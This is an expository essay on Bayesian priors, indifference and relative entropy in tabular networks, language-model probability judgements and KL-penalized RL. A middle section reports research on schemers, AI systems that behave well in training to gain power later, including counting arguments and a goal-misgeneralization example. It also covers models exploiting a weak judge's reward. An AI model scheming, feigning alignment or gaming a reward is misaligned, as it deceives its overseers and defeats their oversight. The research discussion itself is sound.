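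The network is trained to minimize logarithmic loss, so it does best when it predicts exactly as a Bayesian would with the generator as the prior. It then predicts on real tables without further training.

The ideal network's predictions for coin tosses depend on the generator that produced its training data. If the generator draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, the ideal network follows Laplace's rule. If the generator makes only fair coins, the ideal network assigns heads a probability of .5 even after 999 heads in a row, as Carnap's Method I would.

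For real tables, the generator's ingredients have the same role as the programming language in Solomonoff's prior. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), *Shaping the Prior* (2026) and *TabICLv2* (2026) describe several generator designs.

| Network | What the generator contains | What this makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Causal models whose links are random neural networks | Nonlinear relations among causally linked columns |
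| TabForestPFN | Boundaries from decision trees as well | Abrupt thresholds |
| TabICL | Causal models, with some links fitted by tree ensembles | A mixture of gradual and abrupt relations |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Causal models whose parameters change over time | Relations that hold only for a while |

Suppose a table gives outputs of 1, 2 and 3 for inputs of 1, 2 and 3. If the generator makes only straight lines, the network predicts 10 for an input of 10. If it makes only step functions with unrelated levels, the output at 10 is 3 unless there is another step before then, and the table contains no information about the level after such a step. If the generator makes both kinds of function, the prediction depends partly on how often the builders set it to make each one.

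*Survival In-Context* (2026) builds a generator for data on how long patients survive and calls the generator's prior the central modelling assumption. But it is hard to measure how much a particular ingredient helps. TabPFN's second version changed both the generator and the architecture, so *Shaping the Prior* concludes that nobody can credit the improvement to the generator alone.

The approach works well in practice. *When to Trust a PFN* places TabPFN and TabICL among the best current methods for prediction from tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) introduces two networks trained only on synthetic tables and tests the family on 38 real classification datasets and 13 regression datasets, using ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. It also states that success depends on the real table resembling those from the generator. This empirical defence of a prior is better than an appeal to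 ignorance because builders can compare generators on real tables.

They can also train on real tables. *TabICLv2* cites evidence that a network trained on real datasets can compete with those trained on synthetic ones, and that further training on real data can improve TabPFNv2. The real datasets then supply part of the prior.

### Counting the goals of trained systems

The failures of the principle of indifference also come up in the debate about whether future AI systems will deceive their developers. In this debate, a schemer is a system that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, examines the reasons to expect training to produce schemers.

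Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the coins or getting the reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, and collect coins only to get through training. There seem to be far more goals that would lead to scheming, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. In *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5*, Carlsmith attributes a fairly large portion of the case for expecting schemers to some version of this counting argument.

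Carlsmith doubts the strict counting argument, which treats training as equally likely to select any individual model. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Spreading probability evenly over restaurants gives a 10/11 chance that Bob ate Chinese food, but if he picks a cuisine first, 1/2 might be the better guess. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure on it rather than a count. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. On this version, the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is a strong argument that training would avoid it.

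Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which argues that we should expect networks to memorize their training data. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes can do anything on other inputs, so more functions memorize than generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right, but the trained network generalized. Researchers have also found networks that generalize badly close to good ones in weight space, but ordinary training avoids them.

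The parody works because spreading probability evenly over functions is Carnap's Method I again, which rules out learning. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. They consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to variables that explain the others. They argue that goals would not qualify even under this version, because attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarizing its behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

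In the comments on the essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that one should count weight settings or programs, not functions. As a toy example of the difference, suppose all 1,000-bit programs are equally probable. If a general rule takes 50 bits to write, the other 950 are free, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs compute it. If storing the training answers takes 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ programs store them and do something arbitrary elsewhere. The rule is therefore 2⁵⁰ times as probable as all the memorizing programs together, although the memorizing programs compute many more functions. Counting this way correctly predicts generalization, and the result for Scherlis and Belrose's badly generalizing classifier supports this approach.

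Schemers might outnumber the intended systems by the same count. Suppose the machinery for scheming takes s bits and works with any long-term goal, while describing the intended goal takes g bits. There are then 2^(g − s) schemers for every intended system. With g = 30 and s = 20, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, and swapping the two values makes it 1 to 1,024. Nobody knows either length for a real network, and both depend on the architecture, just as program length depends on the machine. The argument is now about simplicity, and the number of possible goals can't decide it alone.

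Belrose and Pope offer relevant evidence about which functions are simple for neural networks. Training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could succeed. But a defender can reply that a capable system already needs to respond to subtle signs, and that a schemer would pursue the same goal throughout.

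*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, applies Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. It argues that "a random goal", like "a random chord", has no definite meaning until someone describes the process that selects it. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals unless someone built in very specific information. The author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution made legs common in such animals. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, which becomes weaker the less the count resembles real training.

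That seems about right. The parody refutes the assumption that all functions are equally likely. And because the number of goals depends on how they are described, counting them can't give a neutral probability of scheming. But rejecting a prior of 99 percent because its measure is unjustified does not establish a prior of 0.1 percent, which also requires a view about what training favours.

### When data outweigh the prior

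With enough relevant data, it hardly matters whether the prior is on weights or on functions. Suppose the network f(x) = w₁w₂x receives noisy observations at x = 1. They average .8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One builder puts a normal prior with variance 1 on the slope, and another puts the same prior on each weight. Both report the most probable setting, which the second builder can find by training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The smallest penalty for a given slope is proportional to the slope's absolute value, so weight decay pulls small slopes all the way to zero.

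| Observations | Estimated slope, prior on the slope | Estimated slope, prior on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .400 | 0 |
| 2 | .533 | .300 |
| 10 | .727 | .700 |
| 1,000 | .799 | .799 |

More data of the wrong kind would not have this effect. For example, another network might use one product of weights as its slope for positive inputs and a separate product for negative inputs. After training on a million positive inputs, it can predict accurately for any positive number. But if all the weights are independent and normal, this training does not change the probability that the slope for negative inputs lies within .1 of zero, which remains .218.

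Large networks have the same freedom in many more directions. Roy and colleagues consider the set of weights that give the same predictions as the trained network on every training input. They prove that networks drawn from this set give different predictions for a new input whenever the weights can change smoothly in a way that alters that prediction but preserves all the training predictions. The prior and the training method then determine the prediction for the new input.

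A prior-fitted network may fail to learn a pattern even from many relevant rows. An exact Bayesian eventually learns any pattern to which the prior gives enough weight, but the network only approximates Bayesian prediction, and only for tables like those it was trained on. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the architecture's symmetries don't guarantee convergence to the right answer on tasks that differ arbitrarily from those in training.

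Goals are a hard case because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a game-playing agent that was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, because the two goals then led to different scores. A successful schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving it would provide no evidence against scheming.

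Carlsmith gives an example of how quickly training could overcome a count that favoured one kind of system. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to select a non-schemer, and a large training run might have more than a million. But something in training must favour the non-schemer. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning involved in scheming could put schemers at a disadvantage, if it uses computation that would otherwise have earned more reward.

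## Priors learned by language models

Nobody writes down a language model's prior, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), for example, reports that when a small version of Llama 3 was asked to count a row of identical letters, its answers leaned towards common numbers, such as multiples of 10. As with a MaxEnt prior, answers based on a learned prior might change when someone describes the same problem differently, and they might not follow conditionalization when evidence arrives.

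### Partition dependence in people

Human judgements also depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people tend towards giving each category an equal probability. They suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The tendency was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

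Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated earlier experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. Some participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, a wording that suggests seven. The table gives the median answers.

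| Event | Median with two possibilities | Equal share on the longer list | Median with the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
| A weather event covering five of seven days | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job candidate gets an offer | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| One of 30 shares does best | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The first three differences were statistically clear, but the last was not. Wording also made no clear difference when participants chose between a safe payment and a risky one.

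*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models people's probability judgements as a weighted average of the probability their evidence supports and the probability the event would have if all the listed outcomes were equally likely. Suppose a recruiter's evidence supports a probability of .2 that a candidate will get the job, and she gives that evidence 70 percent of the weight. If she considers only "offer" and "no offer", her estimate is .7 × .2 + .3 × .5 = .29. If she lists ten candidates, it is .7 × .2 + .3 × .1 = .17.

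If the evidence established the figure of .2, MaxEnt would give it both times, because its answers depend on the list only where the constraints leave a choice. The recruiter's answers depend on the list even when she has good evidence, so a person or a language model can be sensitive to wording without maximizing entropy.

The list of possible cases also affects how people learn. According to Fox and Levav's *Partition-Edit-Count* (2004), people often condition on new information by striking out the cases it excludes and counting the rest. This works for a fair die that came up even, but not for the Monty Hall problem, because it leaves out how the host chooses which door to open.

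### Dividing a question put to a model

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for similar effects in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as one sentence implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

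Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent answers must average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for the other two forms. A drift towards equal shares would pull every yes-or-no answer towards 1/2. The table compares the average answers with those expected from a 28 percent pull, the size that fits Jev's answers about single labels.

| Question | Coherent average | With a 28 percent pull towards 1/2 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
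|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | .333 | .380 | .380 | .238 |
| Is it one of the other two? | .667 | .620 | .624 | .435 |
| Is it not X? | .667 | .620 | .674 | .498 |

The pull towards 1/2 also fits Jev's answers about "one of the other two", but not its answers about "not X". It doesn't fit Qwen's answers at all, because it would have raised the average probability for single labels. Qwen's three single-label probabilities sum to 0.71 on average, while Jev's sum to 1.14. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Both systems showed the reverse, giving "one of the other two" a lower probability than "not X".

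Numerical estimates from more recent models also depend on how researchers divide a question. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7 for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of the 89 block groups that make up those tracts. They asked about each area separately and averaged three answers for each. Each tract's population equals the sum of its block groups' populations, but the sum of a model's block-group estimates differed from its own tract estimate by a median of 12.0 percent for gpt-6.1-sol and 12.6 percent for grok-4.7. Random variation between runs would account for a difference of only 4.8 to 6.4 percent.

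A second study used 300 tracts, some of which consisted of a single block group. Three OpenAI models gave estimates for these areas that were 17 to 29 percent lower when the question called them block groups than when it called them tracts.

Shah and colleagues attribute the mismatch to models pulling their estimates towards a typical size. Suppose a model moves each estimate halfway towards a typical figure, which is 1,200 people for a block group and 4,000 for a tract. For a tract of 4,000 people, its estimate is 4,000. If the tract has five block groups of 800, the model gives each block group 1,000, for a total of 5,000. If it has two block groups of 2,000, the model gives each 1,600, for a total of 3,200. Most of the tested models showed this pattern, with totals too low for tracts with two block groups and too high for tracts with five.

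Each of these estimates can be reasonable on its own, because it is sensible to guess closer to the typical size when unsure about an area. Simple regressions that estimated one area at a time were inconsistent in the same way. More reasoning did not reduce the inconsistency. The median mismatch for gpt-6.1-sol was 12.0 percent at low reasoning effort and 13.4 percent at high effort.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf et al., 2026) tested a similar requirement for opinions and other characteristics of populations. If a model estimates that 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men support a policy, and the two groups are equally large, it should estimate overall support at 50 percent. The researchers divided populations into ever smaller groups and found that frontier models widely violated this rule. When they asked models to answer as members of each group, the combined answers often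 matched human data better than the models' answers about the whole population. Finer divisions can therefore improve a model's answer, but researchers need outside data to know when they do.

### Changing the order or the wording

A model can also favour an option because of its label or position. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models a choice whose outcomes were all described as equally likely. Models agreed when asked directly, but Mistral-Large still gave outcome "A" a probability of .81 of coming next when there were two outcomes, .45 when there were four, and .41 when there were six. Equal probabilities would be .5, .25, and .167.

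*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' predictions shift towards the earlier options as a list grows, even when the researchers reverse the numbering. People show nearly the opposite pattern, with their judgements shifting towards an even spread.

*Judged in Company* (2026) examined five models that judged many items in one prompt, deciding, for example, whether each text was harmful or what grade each answer deserved. Rewording the instruction or renaming the keys changed at most 4.2 to 8.4 percent of decisions, depending on the model and task, while changing which other items shared the prompt changed 11 to 22 percent. For star ratings, which leave less room for interpretation, changing the other items altered only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions.

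A model that assigns equal probabilities isn't necessarily ignorant. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes an experiment about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Claude answered that they were equally likely to be doctors in all 420 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 99.8 percent. A model might give this answer because its training discouraged stereotypes, rather than because it lacked information about the proportions of men and women in medicine.

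Some recent models do well on simpler checks. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation nearly always summed to 1, unlike those of many people who did the same task. GPT-5 still sometimes gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of the two events alone. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested as forecasters were highly consistent about mutually exclusive outcomes.

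### The martingale test

Researchers can test whether a model conditionalizes without knowing its prior. If it does, its current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each observation. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in seven of ten tosses. The table shows the probability that each of three people assigns to heads on the next toss, now and after one more result.

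| Method | Now | After a head | After a tail | Expected later probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | .667 | .692 | .615 | .667 |
| Expecting streaks | .667 | .800 | .500 | .700 |
| Always one half | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 |

The person who expects streaks can foresee that her probability of heads will rise on average, so she isn't conditioning. Someone who always gives heads a probability of one half passes the test but learns nothing. A Bayesian must pass the test, but passing doesn't show that the predictions are good.

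Researchers can apply the test to a language model by putting the ten tosses in a prompt and generating many continuations. The model's probability of heads, averaged over the continuations, should be the same for the twentieth toss as for the eleventh. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used checks based on this property in three experiments. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that language models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

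Later studies complicate that conclusion. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) cite work by Gupta and colleagues that used biased coins, for which the correct posterior is known. The title of that work, "Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian", suggests a more favourable conclusion. Filbry, Melo and Gal also cite evidence that models weigh an example by its position in the prompt, and that a model can be Bayesian on average over many orderings without being Bayesian for any one of them. The order would make no difference in an exchangeable model.

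*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the martingale property to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift can't be learning about the question, because the model received no information except its own answers. Starting the prompt with five answers from separate runs largely removed the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to avoid it. But a stable average doesn't prove that the model has the martingale property, since individual sequences could still violate it in ways that cancel out.

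### Updating when the prior is stated

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior that researchers give them. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior probability of each class and the probability of each experimental result given each class. The model chose an experiment, received the result and reported new probabilities. It repeated this up to six times.

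Without step-by-step reasoning, all five open models tested strayed far from the correct posterior. By the end, each gave the true class a probability at least 0.3 lower on average than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it were almost exactly right, and one, Gemma-4-31B, matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but could not run one and reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

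This shows that models can conditionalize when the prompt states the prior and the likelihoods. It is weaker evidence about learned priors, because the stated prior replaced whatever prior the model already had. A second experiment, in which the models played 20 questions about animals, came closer to testing the models' own probabilities. The researchers still imposed equal starting probabilities on the animals under consideration, but they computed the correct update from each model's own estimates of how probable an answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma-4-31B remained mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

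Training can also improve how models update their beliefs. Filbry and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues on "Bayesian teaching", which fine-tunes models to update as a Bayesian would. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training models on the outcomes of forecasts made their probabilities more consistent, even though the training did not reward consistency.

### A Judy Benjamin test

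None of these experiments gives a model a message like the one Judy received, which specifies only a conditional probability. A simple test would be to give a model Judy's map and the officer's message and ask for the probability of Blue. With odds of 99 to 1, the popular answer of .5 would be easy to tell from the relative entropy answer of .654, but with 3 to 1, rounding might hide the difference.

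The researchers should also include a message that rules out Red Second completely, to see whether certainty makes the model's answer jump. They would need a new story with the same structure, such as a parcel lost in one of four depots, because a model's training data probably include discussions of Judy.

To check for the martingale property, researchers could tell the model beforehand that the message will give odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, and ask for the probability of Blue before and after the message. In another version, they could state how well Judy's description fits each area, so that Bayes' theorem gives a definite answer. Comparing the versions would show whether the model's answers depend on where the message came from or only on its wording.

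### Asking models for priors

Some statisticians want to use what a model has learned as the prior for their own analysis. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) compared priors from several models with those of human experts. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the experts'. When asked about the sizes of effects in research, most models centred their priors on small effects of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centred its on 0.5. Asking a model to play an expert in a different field made no noticeable difference. The choice of model mattered more than the task. Human experts also disagreed with one another.

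Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT o4-mini for priors about heart disease and concrete strength. They used relative entropy to measure how far each prior was from what the data supported. Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT. Each model suggested both weak and more informative priors, and the more informative ones were often too confident.

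An overconfident prior can mislead researchers. Suppose a drug helps four of the first ten patients in a trial. A uniform prior then gives the next patient a .417 chance of benefiting. A language model's prior centred on .7 gives .55 if it has the weight of 10 earlier patients, and .673 if it has the weight of 100. If the model's figure of .7 is wrong, the estimate will take much longer to correct with the 100-patient prior than with a uniform one.

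*AutoElicit* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for its priors directly and also inferred them from the model's predictions on examples in a prompt. The two sets of priors differed. The inferred priors were often centred on zero, meaning no effect, as if the model were not using the background knowledge that it could state when asked.

### Human habits, poor measurements or no single prior

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human errors. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 for the same probability and found that the answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight human biases and found behaviour consistent with them in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. But imitation of human errors explains the newer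 results less well. Qwen's single-label probabilities sum to less than 1, while people's tend to sum to more, and many models favour the first option instead of spreading probability evenly.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the way researchers measure probabilities. The table's figures for Qwen come from the probability that the first word of its answer would be "yes". On this measure, the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen to write its probabilities down, the average sum was 1.05. However, 70 percent of the written probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) likewise finds that most of the confidence levels models report are one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100.

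Observing a model's choices doesn't solve the problem. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers told models to choose at random with stated odds, and the models gave the most likely answer almost every time. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that gpt-5.2 did the same and that gpt-4.1-mini always picked the first option.

Some of the inconsistency would remain even with better measurement. Shah and colleagues asked every question in the same format and allowed for random variation, and the estimated populations still didn't add up. The wording of a question can sometimes be evidence, since someone who asks specifically about Sunday may have a reason. But an area's population doesn't depend on whether officials call it a tract or a block group.

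A simpler explanation is that a language model has no single prior, and that each prompt produces its own. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating reaching various levels. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers broke the laws of probability for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking in a single conversation reduced the share to one in 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. This suggests that the models can follow the rules, but only when their earlier answers are in the context. A separate prior for each prompt also fits the two different priors from GPT-3.5.

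If so, users have to reconcile a model's answers themselves or have another system do it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model answers a group of related forecasting questions and then revises the forecasts together, using its earlier reasoning, which made them more consistent and more accurate. In the census study, averaging the tract estimate with the sum of the block groups reduced the error for tracts in every setting. Asking for all the numbers in one prompt also made them add up, but usually made the block-group estimates less accurate. It is easy to make estimates consistent without making them accurate. Multiplying each area's size by the county's average population density gives figures that add up perfectly but have a median error of 62 percent for tracts.

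## Relative entropy in the training of AI systems

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on a reward and penalize it for moving away from its original probabilities (the learned prior), as measured by relative entropy. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct. It may also come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns from their choices how to score answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically includes the penalty because a model that maximized the learned reward alone might exploit errors in that reward.

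### The optimum under a KL penalty

Call the original model the reference model, and let q(x) be the probability it gives to answer x. Let r(x) be the reward for that answer. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(x) r(x) − β D(p, q),

where β is the price of relative entropy. To find the maximum, define

p*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/q(x)) + β log Z. When we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

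β log Z − β D(p, p*).

Z does not depend on p, and D(p, p*) is zero only when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized. For example, if the reference model answers politely 20 percent of the time, and a polite answer earns a reward of 1 and a rude one 0, the optimal model answers politely 40 percent of the time when β is 1 and 93 percent when β is 0.25.

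This is the minimum relative entropy update for a fixed expected value, with the reward as the constrained quantity and 1/β as the multiplier. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from the constraint instead of the reward and present their method as a generalization of Jaynes's principle. They took a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, about 7 percent of them about women, and looked for the closest distribution in which half were about women. The formula gives that distribution exactly, but the network trained to match it reached only about 36 percent.

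Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the optimum as a posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence given each answer. A likelihood can't exceed 1, but subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards keeps exp(r/β) within that limit without changing the optimum. They argue that the method succeeds because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the answers with the highest reward. Other methods that minimize a divergence work well even though they aren't reinforcement learning.

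The reading is literally correct in one case, which Dymetman (2026) considers in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. As β approaches zero, the probability of incorrect answers goes to zero and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so the limit is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. For other rewards, the "evidence" is harder to identify. Nobody has observed an event whose probability is exp(r/β), and the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β. Dominiak and colleagues' theorem showed that a rule needs to meet only weak conditions to match conditioning in some enlarged space. Korbak and colleagues themselves note that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

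### A Judy Benjamin shift in a policy

The formula also reproduces the shift in Judy's confidence that she was in Blue territory. The following example uses invented numbers. A reference model opens half its answers with A and half with B. After A, it continues with A₁ or A₂ equally often. A developer wants A₁ to be three times as common as A₂ and has no opinion about how often the model should open with A.

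If she asks for the distribution with the least relative entropy to the reference model, the probability of A falls from .5 to about .467, for the same reason that Judy's probability of Red fell. She could also get the 3 to 1 ratio by setting the reward for A₁ higher than the reward for A₂ by β log 3, or about 1.099β. That difference doesn't determine how either reward compares with the reward for B, which is 0 here.

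| How the developer gets 3 to 1 | Reward for A₁ | Reward for A₂ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for A₂ only | 0 | −1.099β | .400 |
| Least relative entropy | .275β | −.824β | .467 |
| Rewards chosen to keep A at one half | .405β | −.693β | .500 |
| Equal and opposite rewards | .549β | −.549β | .536 |
| Bonus for A₁ only | 1.099β | 0 | .667 |

So the direction of the shift depends on the rewards. Comparisons between A₁ and A₂ can't determine the direction, because they measure only the difference between the two rewards. The developer also needs to compare A₁ and A₂ with B.

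Judy's shift looked like an error because she could foresee it and had learned nothing about Blue. No principle requires a policy's probabilities to stay where they were, because a policy isn't an opinion about the world. If A and B are two equally good ways to begin a poem, it isn't a mistake to open with A 46.7 percent of the time. But the shift is as much of an error as Judy's would be if A means "the patrol is in Red" and users read the model's probabilities as a forecast.

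The side effect can be unwelcome even when no one reads the probabilities as beliefs. Suppose the biography model writes about scientists 1.5 percent of the time, and 7.4 percent of those scientists are women. If a developer requires only that half of the scientists be women, the solution with the least relative entropy also cuts the share of scientists from 1.5 to about 0.8 percent, because writing about fewer scientists meets the requirement with a smaller change from the original distribution. She can prevent this if she thinks to add a constraint on the share of scientists.

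### What the reference model contributes

A KL penalty avoids the partition problem because the reference model already divides each answer's probability among its wordings. By Seidenfeld's lemma on refinement, the result is the same whether the developer counts an answer once or lists each wording separately, as long as all the wordings earn the same reward.

The drawback is that the trained model inherits the reference model's biases. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct proof 15 times the probability of another, so does the optimum. When rewards differ, a low β exaggerates the difference. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies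 the ratio by more than 10⁴³. The optimum itself then has almost no variety, so better training would not restore variety.

The reference model also limits what the reward can achieve. For rewards between 0 and 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that the optimal policy can't make any output more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148, so an answer that began with a probability of one in a million can't exceed about one in 6,700.

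GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair that sets a threshold for a good answer and adjusts the rewards above it by β times the logarithm of a ratio of reference probabilities. The optimum then gives every good answer the same probability. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this improved both quality and diversity. But the result again depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose one correct proof has nine acceptable wordings and another has one. If each text is equally probable, the first proof gets a probability of .9, whatever probabilities the reference model gave the two proofs.

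Inheriting from the reference model is meant to keep a system safe by keeping it close to behaviour that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show theoretically that this becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. The bound on Solomonoff's prior suggests why. If the predictor still gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰ to the hypothesis that the trusted person follows some simple, harmful policy, an agent can follow that policy for ever with a total relative entropy of at most 20 bits. A small relative entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that the trusted person would ever behave as the agent does. Cohen and colleagues think today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found related evidence when they fine-tuned a language model.

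The penalty has had mixed results in experiments on current models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing it from the training of a trillion-parameter model made the entropy collapse and the reward crash. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four strengths of penalty while training Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a weaker judge. At all four, evaluation by a stronger judge showed that the model was exploiting the weaker judge's errors. These results are compatible, because a penalty can stabilize training without correcting a bad reward.

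Networks may also miss the optimum. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct when the first symbol matches the last. In the trained model, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the model can't represent the reference model conditioned on correctness. Nine sequences are correct, but the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97 percent on 000 alone when β was 0.1. Other models with the same limitation come much closer to the conditioned distribution, but they make more mistakes, which a low β penalizes more than lost variety.

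### Entropy bonuses and the list of actions

Some training methods reward entropy to keep a system trying different actions. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) implies that this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. The bonus's effect therefore depends on how the actions are listed.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) considers an agent with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. With no reward, an agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions goes there two-thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues instead reward the entropy of where the agent ends up, so it goes to each place half the time. In a deterministic world, this means adding up the probabilities of actions with the same result before taking the logarithm. The agent learns which actions are interchangeable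 by guessing which ones could have caused each move it observes.

A language model's actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words from which it builds text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) defines token entropy as the entropy of the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary at a given position. Suppose the answers "yes" and "no" earn the same reward, but there is one way to build "yes" from tokens and two ways to build "no". If the bonus is the entropy of the whole token sequence, the model should say "no" two-thirds of the time.

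Averaging the entropy bonus over tokens makes the result depend on the vocabulary in a different way. Suppose "yes" is one token and "no" is three, with the last two certain once the first is chosen, and the bonus is the average entropy over all the tokens produced. Saying "no" adds two tokens with zero entropy, which lowers the average, so the bonus is largest when "yes" has a probability of about .68. If each answer were a single token, that probability would be .5.

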